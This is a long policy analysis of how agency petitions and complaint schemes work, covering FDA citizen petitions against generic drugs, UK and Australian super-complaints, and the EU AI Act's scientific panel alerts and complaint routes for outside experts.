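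A company can petition to weaken a rule that applies to it, or to obtain a new rule that hurts its competitors more. The second kind of petition is hard to recognise. In 2001 General Motors asked NHTSA to require daytime running lamps on cars and light trucks, a requirement that could have improved safety, raised rivals' costs, or both. In 2016 the National Chicken Council asked for clearer labels on raw stuffed chicken that looks cooked, which could have protected consumers as well as the industry's reputation.

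### Results by petitioner

Business filed 170 of the 290 petitions in Walters's study of three agencies. It asked to soften or repeal a rule in 57% of its petitions, while 94% of petitions from public interest groups sought new or stronger rules. The table shows how many of each group's petitions were granted, calculated from the percentages Walters reports.

| Petitioner | Filed | Answered | Granted | Share of answered petitions granted | Share of all petitions granted |
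|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single companies | 98 | 68 | 23 | 33.8% | 23% |
| Industry associations | 72 | 42 | 22 | 52.4% | 31% |
| Public interest groups | 78 | 35 | 12 | 34.3% | 15% |
| Individuals | 41 | 30 | 6 | 20.0% | 15% |
| All business | 170 | 110 | 45 | 40.9% | 26% |
| All others | 120 | 65 | 18 | 27.7% | 15% |

Agencies granted 40.9% of the business petitions they answered and 27.7% of the others. Walters reports this gap as statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the numbers are small enough that nine more grants to the other petitioners would have closed it. When agencies answered, public interest groups won about as often as single companies. But agencies answered less than half of public interest groups' petitions, compared with more than two-thirds of single companies' petitions. If unanswered petitions count as failures, single companies won 23% of the time and public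 interest groups 15%.

Agencies answered individuals most often, but usually refused their requests. Experience seems to help companies. Those that had filed at least one other petition in the period won 44.4% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the rest.

Public interest groups got their grants fastest. At any given time, they were 68% more likely than industry associations to receive one, and about twice as likely as single companies. This evidence is limited because the timing analysis included only 11 grants to public interest groups.

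### Why Walters finds influence but not capture

Walters applies a three-part test for agency capture from the political scientist Susan Yackee. If an agency is captured, one group should be the main petitioner and should consistently influence the agency. The agency should also move towards that group's wishes even when the evidence supports a different decision.

Business as a whole passes the first part, but Walters thinks single companies and industry associations want different things and should be counted separately. Counted that way, single companies account for 34% of petitions, public interest groups for 27% and associations for 25%, so no group dominates. No group wins on every measure either. For example, only public interest groups were more likely than individuals to see their petitions become final rules. He therefore sees no need to apply the third part.

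The kinds of request that succeed are also evidence against the most worrying form of capture, in which companies use petitions to burden their rivals. If that were happening, we would expect single companies to do better than associations, whose members compete with each other, and to do better when asking for new rules than when asking for relief. Instead, associations did better than single companies, and single companies did better when asking for relief. Once a single company got an answer, its chance of a grant was 41.5% if it wanted a looser rule and 25.5% if it wanted a stricter one.

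Walters concludes that agencies mostly use petitions to make small repairs to existing rules. He finds this restraint striking because few people watch this stage of rulemaking. An agency usually hears only from the petitioner, so it could quietly give companies what they want.

Walters's data can't settle the question, though. His finding that no group dominates depends on treating companies and the associations that represent them as separate groups. He also has no independent measure of what would have served the public, so he can't tell whether agencies granted business petitions because of who sent them or because they were sensible. He accepts that the success of requests for looser rules is consistent with companies gradually freeing themselves from regulation.

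The data also exclude influence exerted without a petition. Walters assumes that people file petitions when an agency needs pressure to act, since anyone can telephone an official. A company with good access may get what it wants by phone and never appear in his figures. In that case, a captured agency might receive few industry petitions and refuse many of them, because only the harder requests would become petitions.

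The balance may differ at other agencies too. A sample of 38 petitions to EPA from 1999 to 2011 included only five from industry, none of which asked for weaker rules, but the sample may be incomplete.

### Drug makers who gain from delay

A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name medicine. Its maker can rely on the original company's safety studies if it shows that the copy is equivalent. Once generics enter the market, the original maker typically loses 45% to 90% of its market share within a year. Prices fall to about half the original level once there are two generics, and to about a quarter once there are six or more. *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (2017) puts the value of delaying generics by even a few months at hundreds of millions of dollars.

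A brand-name drug company can petition the FDA to require more tests before it approves a generic, for instance by arguing that the body may absorb the copy differently. Because the argument could be right, the agency's scientists must study it while the generic's application is pending. If the FDA delays approval until they finish, the company keeps its monopoly in the meantime.

*Citizen Petitions* (Carrier and Minniti, 2016) examines all 124 petitions of this kind filed from 2011 to 2015. Brand-name companies made up 92% of the filers. The study counts 100 of the FDA's 109 decisions on these petitions as denials and nine as grants. Carrier had earlier studied a wider set of drug petitions from 2001 to 2010, of which the agency granted 19%.

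The FDA reports a lower denial rate than Carrier and Minniti do. It denied 71% of the 265 petitions it resolved from 2008 to September 2023, granted 4%, and granted 22% in part, according to its *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications*. Petitioners withdrew the rest. The rates differ mainly because Carrier and Minniti read each partial grant to see whether the petitioner had won anything important, and judged that it had lost in 17 of 23 cases. For example, Allergan wanted the FDA to require more tests on copies of its eye medicine Restasis. The FDA refused but agreed to disclose the testing methods it would accept, so the official result was a partial grant.

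The timing of the petitions is also suspicious. For 39% of the brand-name products involved, a petition arrived within six months of the end of a patent or other period of legal protection, and the FDA granted only 2% of these late petitions. Bayer filed one about its contraceptive device Mirena a day before a patent expired. The average petition also grew from 14 pages in 2011 to 32 in 2015, and the FDA granted only one of the 31 longer-than-average petitions it decided.

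None of this proves bad faith in a particular case. A company has an innocent reason to object late, because that is when the FDA is likely to be considering generics. Some petitions also raise real problems. In 2011, for example, two companies asked for limits on potentially harmful impurities in the painkiller oxycodone, and the FDA largely agreed.

The case against ViroPharma looked stronger. In 2017 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, sued the company over its campaign against generic versions of a drug for a serious gut infection. Carrier's *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* (2018) reports that the FTC accused ViroPharma of sending the FDA 24 petitions and 22 other filings without supporting clinical data. The FTC said this cost hundreds of millions of dollars. An appeals court upheld the suit's dismissal in 2019 because the alleged conduct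 had ended years earlier, so the case did not establish whether the petitions were a sham.

It is also hard to tell how much delay petitions cause. The FDA counted only nine petitions that delayed approvals between 2008 and 2015, affecting ten applications. Carrier objects that the agency counts no delay when it answers a petition within the legal deadline, even if reviewing the petition slowed the approval. Carrier and Minniti found that the FDA approved six generics on the same day it denied petitions against them, and another 17 within the same month. The agency may have been holding back approvals until it had dealt with the petitions. Or, as Carrier suggests, it may have held back the denials so that brand-name companies had less time to sue before the generics went on sale, in which case the petitions themselves caused no delay.

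### How the law responded

In 2007, Congress tried to stop the abuse. It barred the FDA from delaying a generic drug because of a petition unless the delay was necessary to protect public health, and it gave the agency 180 days, later cut to 150, to decide such petitions. It also let the FDA dismiss a petition quickly if its main purpose was delay and it raised no valid issue on its face.

Brand-name companies then filed an average of 16 petitions a year against generics, up from nine. As of early 2018, the FDA had never used its power to dismiss petitions quickly. It found the conditions for doing so extremely difficult to meet, because a petition full of safety concerns rarely shows why the company filed it.

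In September 2019 the FDA issued final guidance on how it would recognise petitions meant to cause delay, and said it would refer them to the FTC. In fiscal year 2023 it received only four petitions against pending applications. It approved 841 applications that year, and no petition delayed any of them. The FDA says the guidance "may have contributed" to the decline. This is plausible, but the number of petitions it resolved had already fallen from 21 to eight in the year before the final guidance, after it published a draft. The FTC's lawsuit may also have discouraged companies.

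A bill in the U.S. Senate (2025) would strengthen the FTC's power to act against sham petitions. The Judiciary Committee sent it to the full Senate in April 2025, and Congress Docket's bill-tracking page, *Stop STALLING Act* (2025), lists no later action.

The 2007 law also disadvantaged honest petitioners. It requires the FDA to handle petitions against generics before other work, including petitions about drug safety. The agency has generally met the deadline, partly by moving staff away from other petitions. A doctor who has found a dangerous side effect may wait longer for a response because Congress wanted faster answers for generic manufacturers.

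Grant rates would not reveal this kind of abuse, because a denied petition counts as a defeat for industry even if the company that filed it earned millions while it was pending. The danger is greatest where a petition can hold up an approval that a rival needs. A defect petition to NHTSA is less useful for delaying a rival, since the rival's car stays on sale while the agency decides.

### Reviewers with a stake in the answer

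An agency can also favour industry without hearing from it if the staff who judge a petition are defending their own earlier decisions. Nuclear petitioners have complained about this at the NRC. The director who decides a petition about a reactor usually runs the office that licensed it and oversees its safety. To grant the petition, the director may have to accept that the office missed something.

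Entergy's argument that frequent successful petitions would reveal a breakdown in regulation helps explain why staff might be reluctant to grant them. A biased refusal is also hard to correct, because the commissioners don't accept appeals and courts generally won't review the decision. The vague rejection criteria that auditors found in 2017 make it easier for a defensive reviewer to refuse.

But the same staff may know the plant better than anyone except its operator. A reviewer from outside the office would have to learn a complicated system quickly, perhaps with help from the operator's engineers, and could end up closer to the industry's view. The NRC's low grant rate doesn't settle the matter, since it could be due to defensive staff, weak petitions, or both.

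Other agencies face the same conflict. When the Center for Auto Safety asked NHTSA to reopen its investigation of Ford cars that slipped out of park, the agency had to judge whether it had been right to close the case.

### Petitioners with undisclosed interests

A petitioner who looks independent may have a financial stake in the result. A competitor could pay for a scientist's tests, or a law firm suing the manufacturer could fund a consumer group. The petition might still be correct. The inventors who petitioned CPSC about table saws owned patents on the safety brake, but the injuries were real. An agency that knows about such an interest can check the petitioner's claims more carefully, especially those about cost and alternatives.

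In September 2023 CPSC proposed to make petitioners disclose their financial interests, sources of funding and certain corporate links. The rule would also have covered people who testify at hearings or take part in the agency's legal proceedings. CPSC received two comments and took no further action until August 2025, when the commissioners voted unanimously to withdraw the proposal.

In *Disclosure of Interests in Commission Proceedings* (2025), the Consumer Product Safety Commission said that disclosure could discourage people from taking part, would duplicate existing federal requirements and raised First Amendment concerns. It also said it could fully evaluate evidence under its current rules. The worry about discouraging people is reasonable for a small charity whose donors want privacy, or an engineer whose employer would object. The argument about evaluating evidence is less convincing,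 because officials can check a test result without knowing who paid for it, but they can't easily tell which unfavourable tests a hidden sponsor left out.

Disclosure also has limits. Petitions to the FDA against generic drugs must already name anyone who paid for them, and most came openly from the company that stood to gain. The FDA knew whose interests were at stake but still had to answer the petitions.

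### New leaders, different answers

A change of government can help industry more than any single petition. The agencies Walters studied received more petitions under President George W. Bush. Businesses filed most of the additional ones, while filings from other groups stayed fairly steady. This may be because companies petition more when they expect a friendly reception. The utilities that asked EPA to loosen its coal ash rule waited until after the 2017 transition. When EPA granted their petition, it also said it would ask a court to pause the lawsuit over the rule. EPA's first proposed changes would supposedly save the industry $28 million to $31 million a year.

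New leaders can also abandon work that began with a granted petition without formally reversing the grant, as happened when CPSC withdrew its table saw proposal. Changes of leadership can also help outsiders, as they did with the PFAS petition.

These shifts can be hard to follow from outside. Inside TSCA's *EPA Closes Out Last Pending TSCA Section 21 Petition Seeking Rule Changes* (2025) reports that trade groups gave no explanation when they withdrew their petitions against Biden-era chemical rules. EPA posted a letter confirming the last withdrawal only after Inside TSCA asked about it. Walters points out that an agency can grant a petition and finish the resulting rule without mentioning the petition. As a result, nobody can say how many of EPA's looser rules began as industry requests.

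### Capture in AI policy

Research on AI policy has documented companies' attempts to influence the law better than whether those attempts succeeded. In 2023 Time magazine published a paper OpenAI had sent to EU officials the previous year, during negotiations over the AI Act. The company argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk by default, and the text the European Parliament approved in 2023 did not treat them that way. But Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter rules, so we can't tell how much difference OpenAI's paper made.

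The best-known study of the subject is Wei and colleagues' *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), based on interviews with 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that overemphasize some goals. The interviews show where informed people think influence operates, but not whether it changed any particular rule.

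Yew and Judge went further in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), arguing that companies use safety techniques and evaluations to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. This is mainly an interpretation of what such techniques do, and a company might adopt them because they make its products safer.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) predicts regulatory capture because innovation is rapid, resources are concentrated in a few companies, and regulators know much less than the companies they oversee. Officials who know how little they understand turn to experts, many of whom work for the dominant companies. These conditions make capture more likely, but they also strengthen the case for a channel that brings in knowledge from outside those companies.

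Groups other than AI developers may also try to use such a channel. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central government regulator for AI, predicts pressure from industries and professions whose income AI threatens, including healthcare, law, education and the media. For example, a doctors' association that petitions against a diagnostic system may know more about the system's errors than any regulator does, and may also want to protect its members' jobs.

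## Do complaints from approved organisations get better results?

British consumer groups with government approval get a public answer to their complaints within about three months, and several of their best-known complaints have led to new rules. The groups file few complaints and prepare them well, and British regulators can respond in many more ways than an American agency that has to grant or deny a petition. These factors probably explain the results more than approval does.

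Under an approval scheme, the government decides which organisations qualify, and the regulator must usually give them a reasoned answer by a fixed date. Australian law calls these organisations designated complainants. This should keep out companies such as the drug makers that petitioned the FDA against their rivals, but it also lets the government choose its own critics and excludes anyone who works alone.

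### The British super-complaint

Section 11 of the Enterprise Act 2002 (*Super-complaints to OFT*) lets a consumer body approved by a minister send a "super-complaint" to the competition regulator. This was the Office of Fair Trading (OFT) until 2014 and is now the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Under the section's current text, the body must argue that a feature of a market "is or appears to be significantly harming the interests of consumers". The feature can be the market's structure or the behaviour of sellers or customers.

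The words "appears to be" mean that the body doesn't have to prove harm conclusively, but it still needs a strong case. About three years into the scheme, The Independent reported that each complaint took "a mountain of evidence" with clear examples from across an industry. Consumer bodies had filed only six by then, half of them from Which?, a consumer organisation that tests products.

The regulator must publish its response, with reasons, within 90 days. A government guide, *What are super-complaints?* (2015), lists seven possible outcomes. The regulator can enforce the law, agree voluntary changes with the industry, study the market, refer it for a full investigation, or recommend that someone else act. It can also decide that no action is needed or that the complaint is unfounded.

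Nobody seems to have published a full evaluation of the results. The table lists eight of the better-known complaints. It probably makes the scheme look more successful than it is, because people remember the complaints that worked.

| Complaint | First reply | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Doorstep lending (National Consumer Council, 2004) | Full market investigation | Lenders had to share credit data and publish prices |
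| Banking in Northern Ireland (Which?, 2004) | Full market investigation | Banks had to explain charges and make switching easier |
| Payment protection insurance (Citizens Advice, 2005) | Market study | Ban on selling the insurance together with a loan |
| Pubs tied to one beer supplier (Campaign for Real Ale, 2009) | No action | OFT looked again and refused again in 2010 |
| Card payment surcharges (Which?, 2011) | Recommended a ban for debit cards | Government limited surcharges in 2013 |
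| Supermarket pricing (Which?, 2015) | Recommended clearer prices and promotions | Asda changed some promotions in 2016 |
| Bank transfer fraud (Which?, 2016) | Refused the action requested | Banks had to reimburse most victims from 2024 |
| Higher prices for loyal customers (Citizens Advice, 2018) | Recommendations to regulators and government | Ban in home and motor insurance from 2022 |

Six of the eight complaints led to some action in the first reply. The regulators seem to keep to the deadline. For example, the CMA announced the supermarket complaint on 21 April 2015 and published its findings 86 days later, according to its *Groceries pricing super-complaint* (2015).

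Change sometimes followed even after a regulator refused a complaint. In 2016, the consumer group Which? asked the payments regulator to make banks do more for customers whom fraudsters had tricked into sending money. *The art of complaining* (Pratley, 2026) recounts that the regulator declined, but the government later made reimbursement compulsory. The complaint may have helped, although losses to this kind of fraud were also rising and the banks had tried a voluntary scheme in between.

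Regulators tend to credit the scheme. In the Office of Fair Trading's *Annual Report and Accounts 2011–12* (2012), its chairman wrote that super-complaints on high-cost credit, card surcharges and travel money had helped it secure "important improvements for consumers". The OFT was assessing its own work and didn't estimate what would have happened without the complaints.

### Payment protection insurance

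The most famous super-complaint was about insurance that covered borrowers' repayments if they fell ill or lost their jobs. Lenders sold it alongside loans and credit cards, often to people who didn't need it or could never have claimed. In September 2005 Citizens Advice, a charity whose local offices advise the public, complained to the OFT that the policies were expensive, full of exclusions and badly sold.

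The OFT responded that December by promising a market study. It published the study in October 2006 and in February 2007 referred the market to the Competition Commission, which could impose remedies. The Commission reported in January 2009 that lenders faced little competition because customers rarely shopped around for insurance while arranging a loan. It decided to ban lenders from selling the two together.

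Barclays appealed, and a tribunal told the Commission to reconsider the inconvenience to customers. The Commission reached the same decision in 2010 and made a formal order in March 2011, five and a half years after the complaint. The 90-day deadline had led to a quick promise to study the market, but it did not speed up the later stages.

Banks also paid more than £38 billion in compensation, but through a separate process in which customers complained to their banks and the financial ombudsman under the financial regulator's rules. *How Super-Complaints Have Shaped UK Legislation and Regulation* (Rankin, 2024) includes payment protection insurance among the harms that super-complaints brought to light. This gives the 2005 complaint slightly too much credit, because the financial regulator was already examining how firms sold the policies. A New Zealand campaigner whom Pratley quotes says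 the British scheme has returned "tens of billions of pounds" to consumers. That claim needs the same caution, because most of the total is almost certainly compensation for payment protection insurance.

The complaint about the "loyalty penalty" moved faster. In 2018 Citizens Advice complained that companies charged existing customers more than new ones for mobile phones, broadband, savings accounts, mortgages and home insurance. The CMA replied that December and put the total cost at about £4 billion a year, according to CMS Law-Now's *CMA makes recommendations in response to "loyalty penalty" super-complaint from Citizens Advice* (2018). The financial regulator, which was already looking into insurance prices, banned the practice for home and motor insurance from January 2022. Customers in some of the other markets got much weaker protection.

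### Complaints about the police

Since November 2018, approved groups have also been able to complain about policing in England and Wales. The police inspectorate, the police complaints watchdog and the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, answer the complaints together. Groups had filed at least seven by the end of 2022.

The law sets no deadline for the final response, and responses have been slow. In December 2018 the civil liberties group Liberty and Southall Black Sisters, a women's charity, complained that police were passing victims' details to immigration officers, which discouraged migrants from reporting crimes. The three bodies took two years to reply. They largely agreed with the complaint and recommended that police stop sharing the details of domestic abuse victims while the government reviewed the practice.

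The government chose a protocol for migrant victims instead of a complete barrier between the police and immigration enforcement, according to the encyclopedia entry *Super complaint*. The three bodies could investigate and make recommendations, but the Home Office controlled immigration policy. The Centre for Women's Justice waited more than two years for an answer to its March 2020 complaint about police officers accused of domestic abuse.

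### Online safety and AI chatbots

Britain's newest super-complaint scheme has, since January 2026, let organisations complain to Ofcom, the communications regulator, about social media, search engines and other services under the Online Safety Act 2023. There is no list of approved bodies, so Ofcom checks whether an organisation qualifies when it files its first complaint and does a shorter check on later ones.

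*The Online Safety Super-Complaints (Eligibility and Procedural Matters) Regulations 2025* set four tests that an organisation must pass to make a super-complaint. It must represent users or the public, be independent of the companies that the Online Safety Act regulates, routinely contribute significantly, as an expert, to public discussion of online safety, and be likely to follow Ofcom's guidance. Money from a technology company doesn't automatically disqualify it. Ofcom must ignore the organisation's social media posts when assessing its expertise, so a research group known mainly for its videos would need other evidence.

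Ofcom has 30 days to decide whether the organisation qualifies and another 90 to answer the complaint, though it can pause the count while it waits for information. Without a pause, the total is 120 days, the same as NHTSA's limit for a vehicle petition. The evidence must be relevant, current and objective, and Ofcom must be able to check it. A complaint about only one service must also concern a matter that is especially important or affects an especially large number of people.

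Which? worried that outsiders couldn't always link a feature to a harm because they can't see inside a company's systems. Ofcom replied in its *Guidance on super-complaints under the Online Safety Act 2023* (2026) that complainants don't have to prove causation conclusively. That should help outside experts, who would otherwise need data that only the company holds.

The Online Safety Act covers only some AI chatbots. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), it applies to those that let people share content with other users, search several websites or databases, or can produce pornography. A chatbot that meets none of these criteria is not covered, even if it encourages a user to commit suicide. An organisation could still report the problem to Ofcom, but Ofcom could do little except pass the report on to the government or another regulator.

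This gap has already limited one case. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X over sexualised images that users had made with its chatbot, Grok. It could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way, according to DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). On 8 December the government began consulting on how to bring more chatbots, image generators and AI agents under the Act, and it plans to put regulations before Parliament in 2027. The proposals concern illegal content, so they would not cover every danger an expert might find in an AI system.

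No organisation had used the new channel by 16 July 2026, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026). It is unclear whether any did between then and December. Ofcom usually announces a complaint only after deciding that the organisation qualifies, so a recent complaint might not be public yet. Ofcom had opened its investigation of X without such a complaint.

### Australia's limit of three

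Australia began its scheme in 2024. Approved bodies can complain to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) about a significant or systemic problem that affects consumers or small businesses. The problem must also involve a possible breach of competition or consumer law, or one of the ACCC's powers. The ACCC must respond within 90 days, stating either what it proposes to do or that it will take no further action, according to Sprintlaw's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Fair Go for Consumers and Small Business) Act*.

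The government approved only three bodies: the consumer group CHOICE, the Consumer Action Law Centre and an association of small business organisations. Their terms run until July 2027, and each may file one complaint a year. The Treasury wanted to protect the ACCC's resources and make the groups think carefully about the quality of their complaints, according to Accountants Daily's *Government unveils plans for ‘super complaints’ body*.

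The three bodies had filed at least three complaints by September 2026. The first, from the Consumer Action Law Centre in March 2025, was about unsolicited selling. CHOICE then complained that electricity companies gave new, cheaper plans the same names as older, more expensive ones, so customers thought they already had the better price. Within months the ACCC was investigating several companies.

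CHOICE did less well in June 2026, when it complained about dangerous and banned products on online marketplaces. The ACCC answered 90 days later. PPC Land's *ACCC declines to probe marketplace sellers CHOICE flagged in complaint* reports that the regulator declined to open a specific investigation into the sellers CHOICE had named and supported changes to the law. Changing the law may be the better remedy if it is too weak, but the products can stay on sale until Parliament acts.

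Three complaints are far too few to calculate a success rate, but they suggest that the ACCC takes the deadline seriously and that an organisation's approved status does not guarantee an investigation.

### Environmental groups and the European Union

Environmental groups have a similar privilege in the European Union but get much worse results. Under the Aarhus Regulation of 2006, they can ask an EU institution to review its own decision, such as the Commission's approval of a pesticide. A group must be independent, non-profit and more than two years old, with environmental protection as its main purpose. It has eight weeks to file, and the institution normally has 16 weeks to reply, or 22 at most.

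No reliable overall success rate seems to exist, but the institutions have very rarely changed a decision after a request. Until a reform in 2021, groups could challenge only measures addressed to particular people or companies, and the institutions rejected most requests without considering the environmental arguments. The reform opened more decisions to review, but in 2023 the Commission still refused groups' requests to reconsider its rules labelling some gas and nuclear projects as sustainable investments.

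The institution that made the decision also judges the complaint, much as the NRC's reactor staff judge petitions about plants they oversee. Groups can go to the EU's courts, but winning there often gets them only another answer from the institution. In 2018 ClientEarth, a group of environmental lawyers, asked the European Investment Bank to review its support for a wood-burning power plant in Spain. The bank rejected the request as inadmissible. The courts ruled that it was wrong to do so, but the final judgment came only in 2023.

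### What explains the better results

A deadline and a small number of complaints can't be enough on their own to get better results, because EPA has the same 90 days for its few chemical petitions and refuses most of them. The European experience suggests that approval isn't enough either. Nobody has run a proper comparison, such as one that follows the same organisation's complaints before and after it gained approval.

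Part of the difference comes from how success is defined. A British regulator counts as having acted on a complaint if it studies a market or writes to a minister. The American record would look better by that standard, because agencies sometimes act on a concern after denying the petition, as the EPA did over air fresheners.

But the wider choice of responses probably also changes what regulators do. A regulator that can only grant or refuse a request at the start has more reason to refuse it. With more options, an official who doubts that a new rule is necessary can still agree to study the problem, and the study may later find enough evidence for a rule, as happened with payment protection insurance.

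Preparation probably matters too. Citizens Advice can draw on problems that people bring to its offices across the country, and CHOICE tests products and has 400,000 members and supporters. In Walters's study, companies with experience of petitioning also did better. A limit on filings should strengthen this effect, because a group allowed one complaint a year will choose its best.

The subjects of these complaints may also have been easier to document. Most super-complaints to the competition regulator concern prices and sales methods, which a consumer group can document by shopping or talking to customers. A hidden fault in a car or an AI model is harder to show from outside, even for an experienced organisation.

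### Who gets left out

Ronald Belt, the Tesla petitioner, could not have filed a complaint under any of the British or Australian schemes. Nor could Justine May, whose letter about her recreational vehicle's tyres led to an American safety rule. Each would have had to persuade an approved organisation to take up the case. The EU's scientific panel on AI has a similar limit, since only experts the Commission has chosen can send a qualified alert.

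New organisations have trouble qualifying too. Which? told Ofcom that a group set up to deal with a new online harm might not have a long record of public comment. A charity for older people might also discover an online danger without having published anything on the subject. Ofcom acknowledged the problem but said the law required every organisation to meet all four tests. It pointed out that anyone can still contact it informally. However, it would not have to give them a formal answer, and it has no power to investigate individual complaints.

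In Australia, critics objected mainly to the limit of three approved organisations. Ad Standards (2024), which handles complaints about advertising, warned that the cap could sideline "underrepresented or less well-funded voices". Consumer Wise Consulting (2024) argued from British experience that the fear of too many complaints was "misconceived". The numbers mostly support that argument. The Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, had received no super-complaints directly by March 2022 (FCA, 2022). Even American channels open to everyone may receive only a few petitions a year about cars or chemicals. Mega-petitions about endangered species are the exception, but a regulator could limit the size of each petition without limiting who can file.

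Some approval schemes leave room for people and groups that haven't been approved. Since 2023, other members of the public have been able to use the EU's environmental procedure through a lawyer or a qualifying group. They must show that the decision affects their rights, or gather support from at least 4,000 people in at least five member states. Several organisations can also file an online safety complaint together, and Ofcom has to check only the one that leads it. Joining a joint complaint is probably the easiest way for a new group to take part, though the Antisemitism Policy Trust, a British charity, objected that the organisations not leading the complaint would escape scrutiny.

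An expert working alone can give evidence to an organisation that qualifies. Suppose a software engineer finds that a chatbot covered by the Act gives dangerous advice to teenagers. She could take her test results to a children's charity, which would have to decide whether they justified a super-complaint, knowing it could not lead another for six months.

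## What do AI laws let outside experts set in motion?

AI laws in the EU, California and New York let outsiders report dangers, but none guarantees a member of the public a reasoned answer. The EU's scientific panel has the strongest channel. Its 60 experts, all chosen by the European Commission, can make the AI Office decide within two weeks whether to act on a general-purpose AI model. Anyone else in the EU can complain about a product such as a chatbot, but only companies that build on a model can formally complain that its developer has broken the rules for models.

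The EU AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A model is the trained software underneath, and a system is the product people use, such as a chatbot. Articles 53 to 55 set out the duties of model developers, which the Act calls providers. The strictest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable or influential ones. These developers must test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

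### How the Commission chose the panel

The Commission invited applications for the AI Scientific Panel in June 2025 and appointed its members on 1 June 2026. Applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience and had to be independent of every AI provider, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules.

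The panel can have at most 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. If enough qualified people apply, each EU country, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway must have between one and three members. People from these countries must fill at least four-fifths of the places, which leaves at most 12 for people from elsewhere. The European Commission's published list includes 11 members from elsewhere, among them the Canadian deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. All 27 EU countries have at least one member.

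These quotas may keep out some strong candidates from countries with many AI researchers. But they give a researcher in Latvia or Malta someone from their own country to contact on the panel, which could matter because there is no official way to send evidence to the panel.

During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They can have worked for one before, as Miles Brundage did at OpenAI. The Commission publishes each member's CV and declaration of interests so that outsiders can check for conflicts. American agencies often know less about the people who petition them.

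### From a suspicion to a qualified alert

*Article 90* of the Act lets the panel issue an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk. This is a much lower standard of proof than EPA applies to chemical petitions. The panel doesn't have to show that the model has harmed anyone or that its developer has broken a rule.

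Members can start preparing an alert without the Commission's permission. They would probably be unpaid for this work, because the Commission pays them only for tasks the AI Office has requested.

More than half of all members must then vote for the alert, so a panel of 60 needs 31 votes, however few members attend the meeting. The panel's rules of procedure must also cover voting by "silence procedure", which normally counts members as agreeing unless they object by a deadline. A majority would be easier to reach if the panel could use this procedure for alerts.

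The alert has to give a contact at the company, describe the facts and explain why the panel is worried. The panel can add any other relevant information, including evidence it has gathered itself. The panel sends the alert through a secure online system, where it can later correct or withdraw it.

The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only when that information arrives. Before acting, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. The panel's secretariat then picks three members to advise on the case. If the AI Office decides not to act, it closes the alert, and the European Commission's regulation does not require it to explain why.

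Under the Act's binding article, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. The Act's introductory text suggests that lawmakers expected more, since it describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*. But recitals only help to interpret a law.

Two weeks is short compared with the 1,254 days that NHTSA took over Ronald Belt's Tesla petition. It is a realistic limit because the AI Office only has to decide whether to look into the matter, as in the first stage of an endangered species petition. But a busy office that doesn't have to give reasons can also refuse with little effort. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff just before its powers took effect.

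### Powers that an alert can open

An alert can lead the Commission to use any of three powers, which it has had since 2 August 2026:

- **Article 91:** it can require a developer to hand over documents and information.
- **Article 92:** it can evaluate the model itself, and may appoint independent experts to do so, including members of the panel.
- **Article 93:** it can require the developer to comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

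A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents.

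The Commission doesn't need an alert to use these powers, but Article 92 gives an alert some extra weight by mentioning it as a particular reason to investigate systemic risks. Without one, the Commission would have to notice the problem and decide it was worth pursuing.

The Commission can also respond to an alert by classifying a model as having systemic risk under Article 52, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. The Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, so the panel's alerts should matter most for models below that threshold that turn out to be unexpectedly capable or widely used. Classification would bring such a model under the strictest duties. Its developer could ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but the Act gives outsiders no similar right to challenge a decision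 not to classify a model.

### Getting the developer's data

The panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, an option Belt never had with Tesla. Only a rapporteur, the member leading a task, can make the request, and at least a third of the panel (20 of 60 members) must support it. The rapporteur must show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than necessary.

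The AI Office again has two weeks to decide, and it must report regularly to the AI Board on the requests and its decisions. This time it must also give the panel reasons if it refuses to ask a company for a document, though, oddly, it doesn't have to explain why it has closed an alert about a dangerous model.

The Commission or the secretariat appoints the rapporteur. Under the rules, the Commission "may" appoint one for each task but does not have to. If the Commission did not want an alert, the members preparing it might therefore have nobody entitled to request data.

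If a request succeeds, only the rapporteur and two contributors may see the information. The other 57 members might have to vote on an alert without seeing its most important evidence. Restricting access protects trade secrets and dangerous technical details, but could make it harder to get 31 votes for an alert that rests on confidential data.

### Complaints from everyone else

Article 85 of the Act lets any person or organisation complain about a suspected breach. The complainant doesn't have to be a victim. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists public interest organisations among those who can use the AI Office's complaints form. Authorities must take complaints into account in their supervision, but the Act sets no deadline and doesn't entitle the complainant to a reasoned decision.

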